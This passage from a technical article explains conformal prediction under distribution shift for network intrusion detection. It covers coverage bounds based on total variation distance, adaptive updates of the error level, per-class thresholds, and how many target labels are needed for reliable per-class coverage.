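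The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 test data contained no scans, so a fixed list of the other four labels would have covered every flow. The conformal sets were larger on average than this list and covered fewer flows. Li found the same differences between datasets with two other language models and with XGBoost, so the differences do not come from one particular model.

### Limiting the loss of coverage

An operator who cannot correct a shift may still be able to argue that it is small. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits the loss of coverage using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

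coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum over calibration flows of [w_i / (1 + sum of weights)] × d_i

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if calibration flow i and the new flow swapped places. The operator chooses the weights w_i in advance, for example by giving older flows less weight.

Suppose 900 old calibration flows each have a distance of 0.5 and 100 recent ones each have a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 0.45, so a 90% target guarantees only 45% coverage. If each old flow has a weight of 0.01 and each recent one a weight of 1, the loss is at most 0.06 and the guarantee rises to 84%.

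This helps with gradual change on one network, where some calibration flows are recent. After a move to a new network, all the calibration flows come from the source network. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for some features was about 0.79 between CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019, and the total variation distance must be at least that large. With equal weights, a large calibration set and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage would therefore be at most about 11%. It falls to zero once the distance reaches 0.9.

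Actual coverage may be much higher than the bound, because the distance also counts changes in features that the detector ignores. Li proves a related bound that avoids this by comparing only the conformal scores of the true labels. But computing those scores on the target network requires labels. Without labels, an operator can sometimes show that the traffic differs too much for the bound to be useful, but cannot show that the distance is small.

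An operator can also use the same bound to calculate the minimum distance between the calibration and test scores from measured coverage. Li's sets covered 39% of disturbed flows instead of 95%, so the distance was at least 0.56.

### Updating the error level after each label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method uses an adjustable error level α_t, which starts at the target α. After each prediction, the operator learns the true label and updates the level:

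α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − error_t)

The error is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 10% and 999 calibration flows, three updates look like this:

| Flow | Level before | Position of the threshold | Result | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900th score | Missed | 0.1000 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955 |
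| 2 | 0.0955 | 905th score | Missed | 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0910 |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 909th score | Covered | 0.0910 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.0915 |

Each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each covered label raises it by 0.0005, so nine covered labels cancel one miss. If more than one in ten labels were missed for long enough, the level would fall below zero, and the sets would then include every label, so the misses would stop. If the level rose above 1, every set would be empty and every flow would count as a miss, which would lower the level again.

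Because the level stays within these limits, the average error rate over T flows differs from the target by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T × γ)

With the values above, this is 181/T, so the error rate could be as much as 18 percentage points above the target after 1,000 labelled flows and 1.8 points above it after 10,000.

Long-run coverage can be correct even when the sets are useless. Suppose every true label on a new network has a higher conformal score than any calibration flow. The first 23 sets miss, the level falls below zero, and the next sets include all labels. Eventually, the method settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine sets with every label. Coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%, but no set helps an analyst. Adding newly labelled flows to the calibration data can break this cycle, and Gibbs and Candès recommend updating the calibration scores regularly.

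As with ordinary prediction sets, good average coverage also does not guarantee that the sets cover attacks.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, where the true value is known by the next day. Coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error level failed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) stresses that the guarantee depends on continued feedback. Intrusion labels, however, often arrive late or not at all. If analysts label only alerts, the method controls coverage only for alerts, and attacks that raise no alert are never counted as misses.

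Later versions are designed to improve coverage over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives short-term bounds without requiring the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises how it builds sets as new data arrive, but keeps the same update of the error level and the same long-run guarantee. Both methods still require feedback on whether earlier sets contained the true label.

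### Separate thresholds for each class

Li's matched calibration results show that overall coverage can be high even when coverage of one class is far lower. On HIKARI-2021, overall coverage was close to 95%, but coverage of the exploitation class was as low as 48%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, coverage of credential-access attacks was as low as 60%. Adding more calibration data did not solve the problem.

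Li then set a separate threshold for each class, using the same disturbed calibration flows. Coverage of the worst class rose from 48% to 98% on HIKARI-2021 and from 60% to 94% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The sets grew noticeably on HIKARI-2021 but barely changed in size on the other two datasets, where they already contained many labels.

These thresholds worked because Li could generate calibration flows that matched the test flows within each class. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds set on source data when the examples within each class may change. They used image and action-recognition data and aimed for 90% coverage.

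| Shift | Classes | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one threshold | Labels per set, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by new people | 60 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| Actions in another dataset with a different sensor | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 4.88 | 13.93 |

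Separate thresholds helped greatly with clip art but hardly at all with the new sensor. For sketches, the worst class improved, but average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes fell from 0.87 to 0.78. The source thresholds alone did not indicate which result to expect.

### Why useful per-class sets need target labels

Han and colleagues prove that, if any kind of shift is possible, no method without target labels can guarantee per-class coverage and also keep the sets as small as possible on every target network. Their argument compares two networks with identical traffic but different labels. In this simplified version, each has 1,000 flows:

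| Flows | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flows with a low attack score | Benign | Attack |
| 50 flows with a high attack score | Attack | Attack |
| 850 other flows | Benign | Benign |

An operator without labels cannot tell the two networks apart, so any method must treat them the same way. To cover 90% of the 150 attacks on network 2, at least 135 of their prediction sets must include "attack". At most 50 of these can be for high-scoring flows, so the sets for at least 85 low-scoring flows must include "attack" too. On network 1, those 85 flows are benign, and the extra labels only create work for analysts. More unlabelled traffic would not help, because the two networks would still look the same.

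A method can always achieve coverage without target labels by returning every label for every flow, so the proof rules out only useful per-class sets. Label-free methods can still work when an assumption excludes one of the two networks. If only the mix of flows has changed, for example, the low-scoring flows must be attacks as often as similar flows were on the source network. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a coverage guarantee by limiting how much the inputs within each class may change. But an operator without target labels cannot fully check whether traffic on a new network stays within such a limit.

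### How many labels are enough

Han and colleagues also show how to set the thresholds with a labelled sample from the target network. For each class, the operator sorts the conformal scores of m labelled flows and chooses a threshold high enough to leave a margin for sampling error. The highest possible threshold is the largest score in the sample. If the target is 90% coverage, the chance that even this threshold falls short can be as high as 0.9^m.

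Suppose there are five classes and the operator wants 95% confidence that all of them have at least 90% coverage. Han and colleagues' procedure allows each class a 0.5% chance of falling short, so

0.9^m ≤ 0.005, which means m ≥ 51

An ordinary per-class threshold needs only nine labelled flows, but it does not give this confidence for the operator's own sample.

The rarer an attack is, the more labelling this sample requires. User-to-Root attacks make up about 0.3% of the NSL-KDD test file, so finding 51 of them by labelling random flows would take about 17,000 labels on average, or roughly 1,400 hours of work at five minutes per label.

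Fifty-one labels per class are enough to avoid including a class in every set, but keeping coverage close to 90%, instead of far above it, takes more. Halving the permitted excess over 90% requires about four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method with a fixed number of labels per class can avoid this rate of growth. The number needed per class also rises with the logarithm of the number of classes.

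In their test on actions by new people, the high-confidence sets were 4.4 times as large as ordinary per-class sets with 79 target labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149. The ordinary method needed about 42 target labels per class to cover the weakest tenth of classes better than thresholds from source data did. With 19 labels per class, its average coverage of those classes was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the source thresholds.

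In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a labelled target sample to train a second model that predicts when the classifier will fail. They then use its predictions to improve overall coverage or to calibrate separate groups of inputs. This could be more practical when some attack types have only a few labelled examples, but a group can still have high coverage even if its prediction sets always miss a rare attack.
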